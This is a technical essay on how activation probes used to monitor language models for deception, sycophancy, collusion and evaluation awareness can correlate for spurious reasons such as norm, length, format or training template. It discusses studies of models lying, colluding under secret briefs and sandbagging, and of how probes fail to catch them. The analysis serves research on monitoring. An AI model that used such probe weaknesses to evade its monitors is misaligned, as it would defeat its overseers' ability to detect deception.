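A weight of 0.2 is large for a random direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector has a weight of about 0.016 on any given direction, so two random probes would correlate at about 0.02 in this example. But fitting a probe can produce a much larger weight, even when the labels have nothing to do with the activations. With 200 such labelled examples per class, chance separates the class means by about 0.1 along each ordinary direction and by about 1 along u. A difference-of-means probe, rescaled to length 1, then has a weight of about 0.15 on u. Two such probes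 would correlate at about 0.7 or −0.7, depending on the signs of their weights. A real difference between the classes would make this weight smaller after rescaling, unless the difference also lay along u.

A linear discriminant divides by the variance, so its chance weight on u is only about 0.002 if its covariance estimate is accurate. A single high-variance direction is therefore a bigger concern for difference-of-means probes than for discriminants, although a discriminant will still put weight on u if the labels differ along it.

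### Rogue coordinates

Sometimes the high-variance direction is a single coordinate of the activation. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine similarity between random tokens in four transformers with 768-coordinate activations. A few "rogue dimensions", often only one to three, accounted for most of the average. Three coordinates accounted for 97% of it in the last layer of GPT-2, and a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% in layer 11 of XLNet.

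A large, constant coordinate can raise the average cosine but has no effect on the correlation between probe scores. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the rogue coordinates also varied by recomputing the cosines without them and checking how well the new values predicted the original ones. Without the top coordinate, the cosines in XLNet's last layer explained only 3% of the variance in the original cosines. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% after removing one coordinate and 23% after removing three. Even after the mean was subtracted from every activation, one to three coordinates still drove the differences between cosines in these two layers. Two probes with weight on such a coordinate would therefore have correlated scores even after centring.

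The values of these coordinates depended strongly on whether the token was a full stop or the first token of the input. Between layers 2 and 11 of GPT-2, two tokens at the first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 regardless of the words, compared with 0.62 for tokens at other positions.

### The first token

The first token often receives a disproportionate share of attention from later tokens, and other tokens with little meaning can too. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such tokens attention sinks. In many models, these tokens also have a few coordinates with enormous values, called massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured them in LLaMA2-7B. The largest coordinate averaged 2,557 and the next largest in magnitude averaged −1,507, while the median magnitude was about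 0.2.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every prompt. This steers it towards a direction that one or two early feed-forward blocks amplify enormously. The resulting massive values persist through the middle layers, until late blocks nearly cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive values at the first position, so the identity of the token hardly matters. The affected coordinates keep nearly fixed ratios to one another, so together they amount to a single direction.

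Massive activations can dominate a correlation computed over all tokens. Suppose a correlation pools every token from many 500-token conversations. In one coordinate, the first token of each conversation has a value of 2,557 and the others are close to zero, so that coordinate has a variance of about 13,000. If the other coordinates have variance 0.25, ignoring the second massive one, then two probes of length 1 that each have a weight of 0.01 on the massive coordinate, and are otherwise perpendicular, have a score correlation of 0.84. A random direction would typically have a larger weight than 0.01. Without the first tokens, the correlation is practically zero. Removing them would barely change a rank correlation, so comparing the rank and Pearson correlations is an easy way to spot the problem, as is a scatter plot.

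If each conversation has one score, for example from the last token of the reply, the first token doesn't contribute to it directly. A fixed first token also has the same activation in every conversation because, as *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a token in these models is not affected by the text after it. Averaging over the whole conversation brings the problem back, since the first token then has more influence on short conversations than on long ones.

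The first token would not distort the correlation of 0.6 if the scores came only from the replies, but other sinks might. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive values only at the first token in LLaMA2-13B, but also at the first full stop or line break in LLaMA2-7B, and at punctuation and words such as "and" in Mistral-7B. A probe that averages over a reply could therefore pick up differences in punctuation. Tuomi left out the first 16 positions when calculating the mean and other statistics, which excludes sinks at the start of the text but not later ones.

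It is unclear how common the problem will be in future models. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, but the models rebuilt the outlier inside it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had more success by adding a normalisation step after each block of a 7-billion-parameter model, which cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520 without making the model's predictions worse. Anyone who pools token positions therefore needs to check the particular model.

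### How many directions carry the variance

A common summary of uneven variance is the effective dimension, which is the square of the sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the full number of dimensions if all directions have the same variance, and 1 if a single direction has all of it. The scores of two randomly chosen probe directions typically have a correlation with magnitude of about one divided by the square root of the effective dimension, which is 0.25 for an effective dimension of 16 and 0.14 for 50.

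Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured the effective dimension of activations in eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The main prompts were 14 questions with one-token answers, each in 16 versions that varied the paraphrase, answer instructions, output format and whether irrelevant text came first. Guda took the activation at the last token of each prompt and first separated the direction that raises the probability of the predicted token. The directions with the most remaining variance formed one group, and those with the next most formed another. In the ten instruction-tuned models, the two groups had average effective dimensions of 4.0 and 10.5. Including the predicted-token direction, the total is 15.5, although the activations have between 2,880 and 8,192 coordinates.

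That total covers only the part of the activation that Guda calls the prediction interface. The rest had an effective dimension of 33 to 65, depending on the model. Adding the figures wouldn't strictly give an effective dimension for the whole activation, because the largest variances would dominate a combined calculation.

The choice of prompts also keeps the effective dimension low. Fourteen questions can differ along at most 13 independent directions, and four changes in wording add only four more if their effects are additive. When Guda used 96 varied story openings instead, the effective dimension of the highest-variance group rose from 4.0 to 13.6 on average and reached 23.4 in one model. It showed no relation to model width with either set of prompts. Guda concludes that the demands of the prompts determine the effective dimension, which seems right. Narrow, templated prompts, like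 those researchers often use to fit and compare probes, may therefore produce larger chance correlations than varied conversations would.

A high effective dimension doesn't rule out a strong correlation between two particular probes. In the 0.81 example, with 4,096 dimensions, u accounts for only 2.4% of the total variance and the effective dimension is about 1,250. The correlation is high because both probes have unusually large weights on u.

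### What the dominant directions encode

In the older word vectors, Mu and Viswanath found that about 10 of 300 directions had much more variance than the others, and that the top two largely encoded how common a word is. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work linking the dominant directions in transformers to word frequency and syntax. In Guda's one-token-answer prompts, the highest-variance group tracked the prompt's wording and format, and the next group tracked which question it contained. If a deception probe and a sycophancy probe both had weight on a direction for format, their scores would correlate across any set of conversations with mixed formats.

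None of this identifies the dominant directions in a chat model's activations over ordinary conversations. Those directions change with the inputs, and one that separates formats in one collection may separate topics or users' moods in another. Someone who finds that a single direction accounts for a correlation of 0.6 between two probes still has to find out how the conversations that score highest on that direction differ from those that score lowest.

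The evidence on whether models use these directions is mixed. Timkey and van Schijndel set the rogue coordinates in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet to zero, and the predictions hardly changed, but few or no later computations could depend on those layers. Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive values in an early layer of LLaMA2-7B to zero, and average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages instead did no harm, so the model needed the values but not their variation. Guda's interventions are more relevant to probes because they disrupted directions along which prompts differ. Disrupting the highest-variance group changed the generated text immediately and often changed what task the model seemed to be doing, while disrupting the next group changed the text only several tokens later.

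A dominant direction may represent the behaviour of interest. Suppose half of the conversations are deceptive, and deception shifts the activations by 20 units along u. This shift alone produces a variance of 100 along u (a quarter of 20²). Two probes with a weight of 0.2 on u would again correlate at 0.81, this time because both detect deception. Removing u would again bring the correlation to zero, so the drop is not evidence that u was an artefact.

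## Activation norm, length and token position

Two probe scores can rise and fall together because something scales both of them. The activation's norm (its length as a vector) does this directly, since doubling an activation doubles w·h for every probe. The number of tokens in a reply, their positions and the model's confidence in its output can also shift both scores.

### The norm as a shared factor

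Give each probe direction length 1, leave out the offset, and write r for the norm of the activation. The score is then

$$s = w\cdot h = r\,c$$

where c, the angular part, is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the probe direction. Two probes on the same activation have their own angular parts, c_a and c_b, but the same r.

Suppose that r is independent of the angular parts and that these are independent of each other. Let m_a and m_b be their means. The average of the product s_a·s_b is then E[r²]·m_a·m_b, where E stands for the average, and the product of the average scores is E[r]²·m_a·m_b. The difference between the two is the covariance:

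$$\mathrm{Cov}(s_a,s_b)=\mathrm{Var}(r)\,m_a m_b$$

So variation in the norm makes the scores correlate only if both mean angular parts are nonzero. If one is zero, a larger norm raises that probe's positive scores and lowers its negative ones, and these changes cancel. If the means have opposite signs, the correlation produced by the norm is negative.

For example, let the norm have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, and let both angular parts have mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The covariance is 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009. Each score has variance

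$$\mathrm{Var}(r)\,m^2+E[r^2]\,\mathrm{Var}(c)=0.0009+1.09\times0.0025\approx0.0036$$

The correlation is therefore about 0.25, although the two probes share no content. The correlation would be 0.67 if the standard deviation of the angular parts were 0.02.

A common mean vector can give both probes a non-zero mean angular part. This may seem to contradict the earlier result that a common vector has no effect on the score correlation. That result concerns a vector that adds the same amount to every activation. Here the norm multiplies the common part, so its contribution varies from one activation to the next. Let u be the activation rescaled to unit length, with mean ū and covariance Σ_u. If the norm is independent of u, then

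$$\Sigma=E[r^2]\,\Sigma_u+\mathrm{Var}(r)\,\bar u\bar u^\top$$

The second term is extra variance along the common direction ū, and it affects every probe with weight on that direction, even if that weight is modest. In Phi-2, the common vector is roughly 40% as long as a typical activation, so a probe direction with a cosine of 0.25 to it would have a mean angular part of about 0.1.

Subtracting the average activation before scoring doesn't remove this term. As with other high-variance directions, it affects difference-of-means probes more than linear discriminants.

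### How much norms vary

The size of the effect depends on the model and the tokens scored. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured norms in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on ten collections of text. For four of these models, the table gives the standard deviation of the norm as a percentage of its mean, measured three quarters of the way through the layers.

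| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 21% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 9% | 90% | 126% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 13% | 140% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 11% | 479% |

If the angular parts are the same as in the worked example, the norm alone would produce a correlation of about 0.02 at the last prompt token in the instruction-tuned Llama and 0.47 in Gemma. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that Gemma's norms vary more because of where the model applies its normalisation steps. Their variation also depends heavily on the text, at 17% on biomedical questions and 88% on scientific papers.

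Pooling all prompt tokens reverses the order of the models. In Llama and Qwen, the first token is an attention sink with a far larger norm than the rest. The formula would give correlations of 0.67 to 0.79 for the pooled tokens of these four models, but it assumes independence, which is a poor assumption here because the first token also has a nearly fixed direction. The norms of generated tokens vary less in most of the instruction-tuned models, so a correlation computed on replies from such a model is less affected by variation in the norm than one computed on whole conversations.

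### Raw, unit-length and norm-only probes

Aparin and Gaintseva also tested whether the norm itself encodes the concepts that people probe for. They used TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment, and CivilComments for toxicity. For each model and dataset, they trained one linear probe on the raw activations, one on the activations rescaled to unit length, and one on the norm alone.

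Rescaling changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points in any of the 28 combinations, while the norm-only probes scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance (50%). On TruthfulQA, for example, the norm-only probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 53.8%, while the other two scored 81.6% and 81.1%. The pattern also held in Gemma, despite its variable norms. So for these concepts, the information is almost entirely in the activation's direction. None of the datasets covers deception or sycophancy in conversation, though a very different result for those behaviours would be surprising.

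The activation norm can affect the correlation between two probes even when it doesn't help to predict either property. Accuracy depends on how well scores separate two classes, while the correlation depends on everything that makes scores vary, including variation within a class. Suppose high-norm and low-norm activations are equally common among honest and deceptive replies, and equally common among sycophantic and candid ones. A probe that used only the norm would be useless for both properties. But if the mean angular parts of the deception and sycophancy scores were positive, both scores would be larger on average for high-norm activations. Each probe could remain accurate, because a moderate change of scale moves few scores across the threshold.

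Aparin and Gaintseva compared accuracies and did not correlate one probe's scores with another's, so their result doesn't show how much of a correlation like 0.6 is due to the norm.

### Output confidence

A model's confidence in its next token could also be a common cause. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal merely repeats this confidence, defined as the probability of the model's top choice. The probe predicted the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

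Carmichael used a partial rank correlation to relate probe scores to losses while controlling for confidence and norm. This method converts all four variables to ranks, then regresses the ranked scores on the ranked confidences and norms, with an intercept. The residuals are the part of the ranked scores that the two controls don't predict. Regressing the ranked losses on the same controls gives a second set of residuals, and the correlation between the two sets is the partial correlation. The method can be applied to two probes by replacing the losses with the second probe's scores.

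These controls removed 57.7% of the raw correlation on average across 13 models, and 60.3% across 14 in a later revision. Confidence accounted for nearly all of the reduction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the raw correlation was 0.650. Controlling for the norm left 0.646, controlling for confidence left 0.236, and controlling for both left 0.240. Adding a control for the entropy of the predicted distribution, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible tokens, lowered it to 0.103. The top probability is therefore an incomplete measure of confidence, and a correlation that remains after controlling for it may still be due to the rest of the output distribution.

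The 57.7% figure shouldn't be generalised to deception or sycophancy probes, because loss and confidence are computed from the same output probabilities and are almost bound to overlap strongly. The small effect of the norm also doesn't rule it out as a cause of correlations between probes, because probe scores scale with the activation's norm and loss doesn't.

More direct evidence that confidence affects lie detectors comes from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026). They point out that models trained to be honest usually give true answers a higher probability than false ones, so a probe trained on such answers may learn probability instead of truth. To test this, they wrote prompts containing questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer to the next question more likely than the right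 one. They tested eight existing probes for truth, lying and deception on this and two other confounders. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests, and many strongly tracked a confounder such as the likelihood of the response. When a model always picks its most likely token, the likelihood of each token it writes is the same as the model's confidence.

If the deception and sycophancy scores each correlated at 0.6 with confidence and were otherwise unrelated, they would correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The observed correlation in the running example is 0.6, so controlling for confidence would leave a partial correlation of about 0.38.

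### Response length and pooling

Length is a plausible common cause of correlations between probes because it correlates with several of the behaviours that people probe for. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, found a rank correlation of 0.18 between the length of a response and its sycophancy rating across 1,200 responses. The correlation was 0.55 for "Authority Pressure" prompts and −0.16 for "Egotistical Validation" prompts, because the most sycophantic replies to the latter were short and effusive. The audit could not determine whether the judges gave longer replies higher ratings because of their length or because flattery takes more words, though the negative correlation is evidence against the judges always rating longer replies as more sycophantic.

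The nearest evidence for deception concerns hallucination, where a model states something false or unsupported without necessarily meaning to mislead. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tended to be longer, and that length alone often detected them as well as more elaborate methods did. How well length works varies by task. In *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), which examined responses meant to rely on supplied documents, ranking by length gave an AUROC of 0.71 for unsupported claims in question answering, but 0.52 in summaries and 0.48 in text written from structured data.

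If length correlated with both probes' scores at 0.55, it could produce a correlation of 0.30 between them, half of the observed 0.6. If it correlated with both at only 0.18, it would produce a correlation of just 0.03. The contribution of length can therefore differ greatly between collections of conversations.

The effect of reply length on the scores depends on pooling, the rule that combines many token scores into one. Mean pooling divides the sum of the token scores by the number of tokens n, so 1/n scales both probes' scores, just as the activation norm does. Suppose every reply contains ten tokens on which the deception probe scores 5 and ten different tokens on which the sycophancy probe scores 5, and both probes score zero elsewhere. Both means are then 1 in a 50-token reply and 0.1 in a 500-token reply. Across a mixture of such replies the correlation is 1, even though the probes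 never respond to the same token.

Taking the maximum has the opposite bias, because a longer text has more chances for a high score. If token scores were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum would be 2.2 over 50 tokens and 3.0 over 500. The maximum scores of two unrelated probes would then correlate at about 0.47 across a dataset with equal numbers of texts of each length.

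Kramár and colleagues saw both biases when they used probes to detect cyber-attack requests in very long inputs to Gemini. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Replacing the mean with the maximum of a moving average cut the misses on long attacks to 2%, but raised false alarms on long harmless inputs from 0.5% to 13.6%. Probes that share a pooling rule would probably make such errors on the same inputs.

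Scoring only the last token avoids averaging, but the kind of token that comes last varies between conversations. One reply ends with a full stop, another ends with a line of code, and a third is cut off mid-sentence by the length limit. If two last-token probes both put weight on a coordinate that responds to full stops, such as one of GPT-2's rogue coordinates, both scores would depend on whether the reply ends with a full stop.

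The choice of tokens to average over also matters. Rathmayr and colleagues average over the response alone, because faithful and unfaithful responses to the same passage have the same passage and question tokens. If two probes average over the whole conversation, a long prompt can dominate both scores, and the correlation between them may mostly reflect what users wrote.

### Checking for these causes

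The quickest way to check whether activation norm contributes to the correlation is to rescale every activation to unit length and recompute it. The probes don't need retraining, because subtracting the offset from a score and dividing by the activation's norm gives the cosine between the activation and the weight vector, multiplied by the weight vector's length. For a pooled score, one rescales each token's activation before pooling. In the worked example, the correlation falls from 0.25 to zero.

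Rescaling can also create a correlation. If most of the variation in the norm comes from one massive coordinate on which neither probe has any weight, the scores don't depend on the norm, and dividing both by it introduces a shared factor. It is therefore worth repeating the check with the norm as a covariate, as Carmichael did. This also brings the correlation to zero in the worked example, and it doesn't create one when the scores are unrelated to the norm. If the two methods disagree, a plot of each score against the norm should show why.

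Length and confidence can go into the same regression, but they need more care because the behaviour may affect them. *The First Token Knows* (2026) compared a model's confidence with the length of its answers and found correlations between −0.11 and −0.25 for three models on two sets of factual questions. On one of the sets, controlling for whether the answer was correct reduced the correlations to between −0.02 and −0.04, which suggests that wrong answers were longer and less confident. If lying also makes replies longer and less confident, then controlling for length and confidence removes some of the correlation that lying produced. A correlation that remains after these controls is fairly good evidence that length and confidence did not cause it, but if the correlation disappears, it is harder to tell whether they caused it or lying did.

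Matching prompts by length avoids assuming that length has a simple, steady effect. *Rift* (2026) reports a measure of deception, based on the rank of the activations, that was 49% higher for prompts asking for lies than for honest prompts, but the lying prompts were also longer. Padding the honest prompts with neutral filler to the same number of tokens reduced the gap to 33%, so about a third of it was associated with length. The AUROC was 1.000 both times. A perfect AUROC before and after matching therefore doesn't rule out a sizeable length effect, which could still contribute to a correlation with another score.

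When padding isn't practical, an alternative is to compare responses of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided outputs into four equal groups by length, and its detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in each group. It was 0.865 for the longest tenth of outputs, but that group had only 31. Estimating correlations requires larger groups, because an observed correlation of 0.6 among 31 conversations has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.31 to 0.79.

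The same approach works for token position. One can compute the correlation across conversations using only the twentieth token of every reply, then repeat this at other positions. If two scores correlate at 0.6 when all tokens are pooled but hardly at all at any single position, the pooled correlation comes from both scores drifting over the course of a reply.

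## Directions shared because of how the probes were trained

The deception and sycophancy scores can also correlate because of the examples used to train the two probes. A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones. If the prompts differ between deceptive and honest examples in the same way as between sycophantic and candid ones, both probes learn that difference as well as the property they are supposed to detect.

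### How a template enters both probes

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method for training deception probes, similar to Bajwa and Poesio's. The honest and deceptive examples contain the same unfinished reply and differ only in the system prompt, which tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The label therefore records which instruction the model received.

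Suppose someone builds a sycophancy set from the same template, with "a candid person" and "a sycophantic person". Subtracting the mean activations largely cancels the wording that both halves of a set share. But in both sets the positive prompt asks for a fault and the negative prompt asks for a virtue, and this difference remains. The sets would also share a difference if only the positive examples had a special instruction, or if one model wrote all the positive replies and another wrote all the negative ones.

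Let t be this common part of the two mean differences, and let c_a and c_b be the parts specific to deception and sycophancy:

$$\delta_a=c_a+t,\qquad \delta_b=c_b+t$$

Suppose that the three parts are perpendicular, c_a and c_b have length 1, and t has length 1.5. The inner product of the two mean differences is then the squared length of t, or 2.25, and each mean difference has squared length 1 + 2.25 = 3.25. For two difference-of-means probes, the direction cosine is

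$$\cos(\delta_a,\delta_b)=\frac{2.25}{3.25}\approx0.69$$

With a common part of length 0.5, the cosine would be 0.20.

The score correlation also depends on how much the scored conversations vary along t. If they vary equally along all three parts, the correlation is also 0.69. If the conversations have similar prompts, so that the variance along t is a tenth of that along the other two parts, the correlation is 0.18. If they mix different kinds of prompt, so that the variance along t is five times that along the other two, it is 0.92. A shared template can therefore produce a strong correlation on the probes' own training data and a weak one on ordinary traffic.

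The prompts used to train a probe strongly affect what it learns. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT, varying the pair of system prompts, the facts in the replies, the layer and the tokens. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the prompt pair explained 71.0%. On a test of whether models lie under pressure about facts they know, a probe trained with the standard prompts did worse than chance (0.374), while one trained with prompts about lying under pressure reached 0.697. These figures measure performance, but if the layer and the rule for combining tokens are fixed, new prompts can change the AUROC only by changing the probe's direction.

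### Filters and patterns

A probe's weights don't show how the property it detects changes the activations. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain this for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the way the signal appears in the data a pattern.

In their simplest example, one channel records the signal plus a strong disturbance, such as a heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly. The pattern is (1, 0) because the signal never reaches the second channel. Yet the two channels' weights are equal in magnitude. In another example, a linear discriminant gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, although the class means differ only in the first.

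Multiplying a probe's weights by the activation covariance matrix gives the pattern, up to scale:

$$a\propto\Sigma w$$

A probe with weights w has the pattern Σw, where Σ is the covariance of the representation. The numerator of the correlation between two probes' scores, w_a·Σw_b, is therefore the dot product of one probe's weights with the other probe's pattern. For a linear discriminant, the pattern points along the difference between the class means. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared this pattern with their probes' weights.

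Two filters can be similar even when their patterns are perpendicular. Suppose a deception signal appears in coordinate 1, an independent sycophancy signal appears in coordinate 2, and the same disturbance affects coordinates 1, 2 and 3 equally. The weights (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1) recover the two signals exactly, so the scores are uncorrelated. The weights still have a cosine of 0.5, because both probes subtract the same disturbance.

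Conversely, a shared template can make the scores of two nearly perpendicular probes correlate. Let c_a and c_b again have length 1, let t have length 2, and let the activations have within-class variance 16 along t and 1 in every other direction. The cosine between the mean differences is 0.8. Linear discriminants divide by the variance, so each has a weight of 2/16 = 0.125 along t, and the cosine between them is 0.015. Their scores correlate at 0.2 among training examples of the same class, and at 0.61 on a mixed set of conversations with variance 100 along t, entirely because of the template.

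Patterns are better than weights for comparing what several probes respond to. *Shared and unique brain network features*, which predicts cognitive, personality and mental-health scores from brain scans, uses patterns for this comparison and warns that weights could make head movement look strongly related to cognition. But a pattern only describes the probe's score, so if the training labels coincide with a template, the pattern includes the template too. In the last example, the patterns are c_a + t and c_b + t.

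### Six metacognitive probes

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, from May 2026, uses probe weights to infer independence among six properties: whether the model is under evaluation, how capable it thinks it is, how risky the task is, how much effort to spend, how expert the audience is, and whether the request calls for a strict answer or open exploration. Each property has 200 pairs of prompts, in which the same question follows one of two framing sentences. For evaluation awareness, one sentence says that someone will score the model's answer, and the other says that a friend is asking casually. The paper trains logistic probes at every layer of five models to distinguish the two versions using activations at the last prompt token. The best probes' average accuracy ranged from 0.63 in a 0.6-billion-parameter model to almost 1.00 in two larger models.

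The dominant component of the mean differences accounts for 68–97% of their variance. The study argues that this component is a shared signal that someone had modified the prompt, and that the fitted probes, with cosines of at most 0.25, isolate separate directions within it.

This interpretation of the component is doubtful. Both prompts in a pair have a framing sentence, so a signal that only registers that a prompt was modified should largely cancel in their difference. A component can also be dominant without being common to all six differences. If the six were perpendicular, with one of length 10 and five of length 1, the first component would explain about 95% of the variance even though they have no direction in common. Standard principal component analysis also subtracts the average of the vectors first, which would remove any part common to all six. This would leave at most five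 components, which fits the 0.0% that the study reports for the sixth in all four models for which it gives a figure.

If there is a large common part, nothing in the fitting procedure excludes it from a probe. Each probe is fitted only to its own pairs, which the common part helps to separate. The common part would get little weight if it varied greatly within each class, but the scores could still correlate through it, as in the example with the discriminants.

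The cosines are also weak evidence because they compare the best probe for each property, and these probes often come from different layers. In Qwen3-14B, most of the best probes were at layers 4 to 6, but the one for audience expertise was at layer 18. Even two probes for the same property might have a low cosine if their layers were that far apart. In the same model, the cosine between the probes for evaluation awareness and strictness was 0.25, which is about 18 times the standard deviation of cosines between random directions in 5,120 dimensions.

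Two further experiments don't settle the question. In the Qwen models, the probes averaged 81% accuracy on new factual questions, but these questions came with the same framing sentences. The study also added all six directions to the activations at once. Across the five models, behaviours shifted as predicted in 16 of 30 cases, close to the 15 expected by chance. A direct test of independence would score all six probes on the same prompts at the same layer and compute the correlations.

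### Reasoning mode or dataset

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*, trained probes to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in Qwen3-14B. Abductive reasoning infers the best explanation of some observations. Each kind's examples came from a different benchmark (LogiQA, ARC-Challenge and αNLI). The probe's accuracy was 100% at layer 32. Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the effects of source dataset, number of answer options and response length from the activations, and accuracy fell to about 33.5%, almost exactly chance.

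But the dataset and the reasoning label are the same variable here. Removing the dataset's effect makes the three class means nearly equal, so a linear probe would score close to chance even if it had detected reasoning mode. The number of answer options can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy stayed nearly perfect on the two datasets with four options. The title therefore overstates the result, because the experiment doesn't show whether the probe detects reasoning, format or topic. That is also a good reason not to call it a reasoning-mode probe.

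Such a probe could correlate strongly with one for an unrelated property. The model answered 73% of the LogiQA questions and 94% of the ARC questions correctly, so a probe for whether the model's answer will be correct could reach an AUROC of 0.68 on these two datasets just by recognising ARC. If it did only that, its scores would correlate with an induction probe's at close to 1 across the two datasets, but hardly at all within either one.

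### Evaluation or format

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to distinguish tests from real use. The probe they selected had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone. On four deception test sets, it classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as tests, 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, 81% of the role-playing ones and 37% of those in a set called AI Liar.

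If someone mixed these test sets with ordinary requests, this probe's scores would probably correlate positively with a deception probe's, because most of the deceptive replies would be to prompts that look like tests. Nguyen and colleagues also found tentative evidence that deceptive dialogues looked more test-like than honest ones from the same set. Mixing sources wouldn't explain that difference, but the dialogues were scripted, and the deceptive scripts may have been less natural.

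In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the purpose and format of prompts separately, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained a standard probe to separate benchmark questions from casual user prompts of similar length, and another probe on both formats for each purpose. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on both formats |
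|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual prompts from a test dataset | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The last row is strong evidence that the standard probe detects format. Rewriting the user prompts in an academic tone, without the benchmark structure, had almost no effect. The second row is harder to interpret, because those prompts are opening lines from a dialogue dataset and don't look like test questions. The probe trained on both formats may have partly learned to recognise the datasets.

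If a probe for deliberate underperformance were trained with multiple-choice tests as positive examples and chats as negative ones, its scores would correlate with the standard probe's across any mixture of these formats. Such correlations could also be negative. Devbunova's probes never classified prompts from AdvBench or HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, as evaluations. Across a mixture of these requests and benchmark questions, a good harmful-request probe would therefore correlate negatively with either of Devbunova's probes. This would not show that models feel less observed when a request is harmful.

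### Collusion or the instruction

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (November 2026), Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees of three to eight language-model agents, some of which received a secret brief to push the group towards a particular option. Earlier evaluations had compared agents with and without such a brief. Mohsin and Rahman added refusers, which received the same brief with a note that they had decided not to go along with it. A probe trained by a published recipe could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46).

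Adding refusers to the negative training examples raised the AUROC to 1.00. Removing the brief and the private messages from the context and scoring the same public messages again lowered it to 0.61. In three replications with another task or model, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Removing the brief gives the probe unfamiliar inputs, which may account for some of the drop. But the probe also flagged 59% of episodes in which colluders never acted on their brief, compared with 90% of those in which they did.

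The probes respond to more than instructions in the prompt. When Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into the agents' weights and gave them no brief, this probe separated them from agents trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the probe mostly detects an active goal that the agent has not refused.

A deception probe trained with instructions to lie might also respond to a secret brief. Suppose this probe and a collusion probe each separate agents with a brief from agents without one at an AUROC of 0.93, and their scores are otherwise unrelated. If the scores within each group are normally distributed, the two probes' scores correlate at 0.52 when half the agents have a brief. The correlation is zero among the agents with a brief, so the 0.52 doesn't show that agents who lie more also collude more.

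### Truth or the prescribed answer

Two labels can also agree on every training example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this in a game from September 2026. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe trained on these trials are the same probe. Their scores correlate at exactly 1 on any inputs.

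On rival trials, the two labels are opposites. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through reward to deceive rivals every time, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit at the final layer, so it ranked the trials almost perfectly backwards. This doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth, because a probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not account for all of the improvement. The prompt also contained the true bit, so the probe may have found a retained copy.

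These two probes would correlate at about −0.87 on rival trials if the ally-trained probe's scores are normally distributed within each class and the other probe nearly reproduces the labels. But in four reward-trained models, the cosine between their directions was positive, at 0.53 to 0.59.

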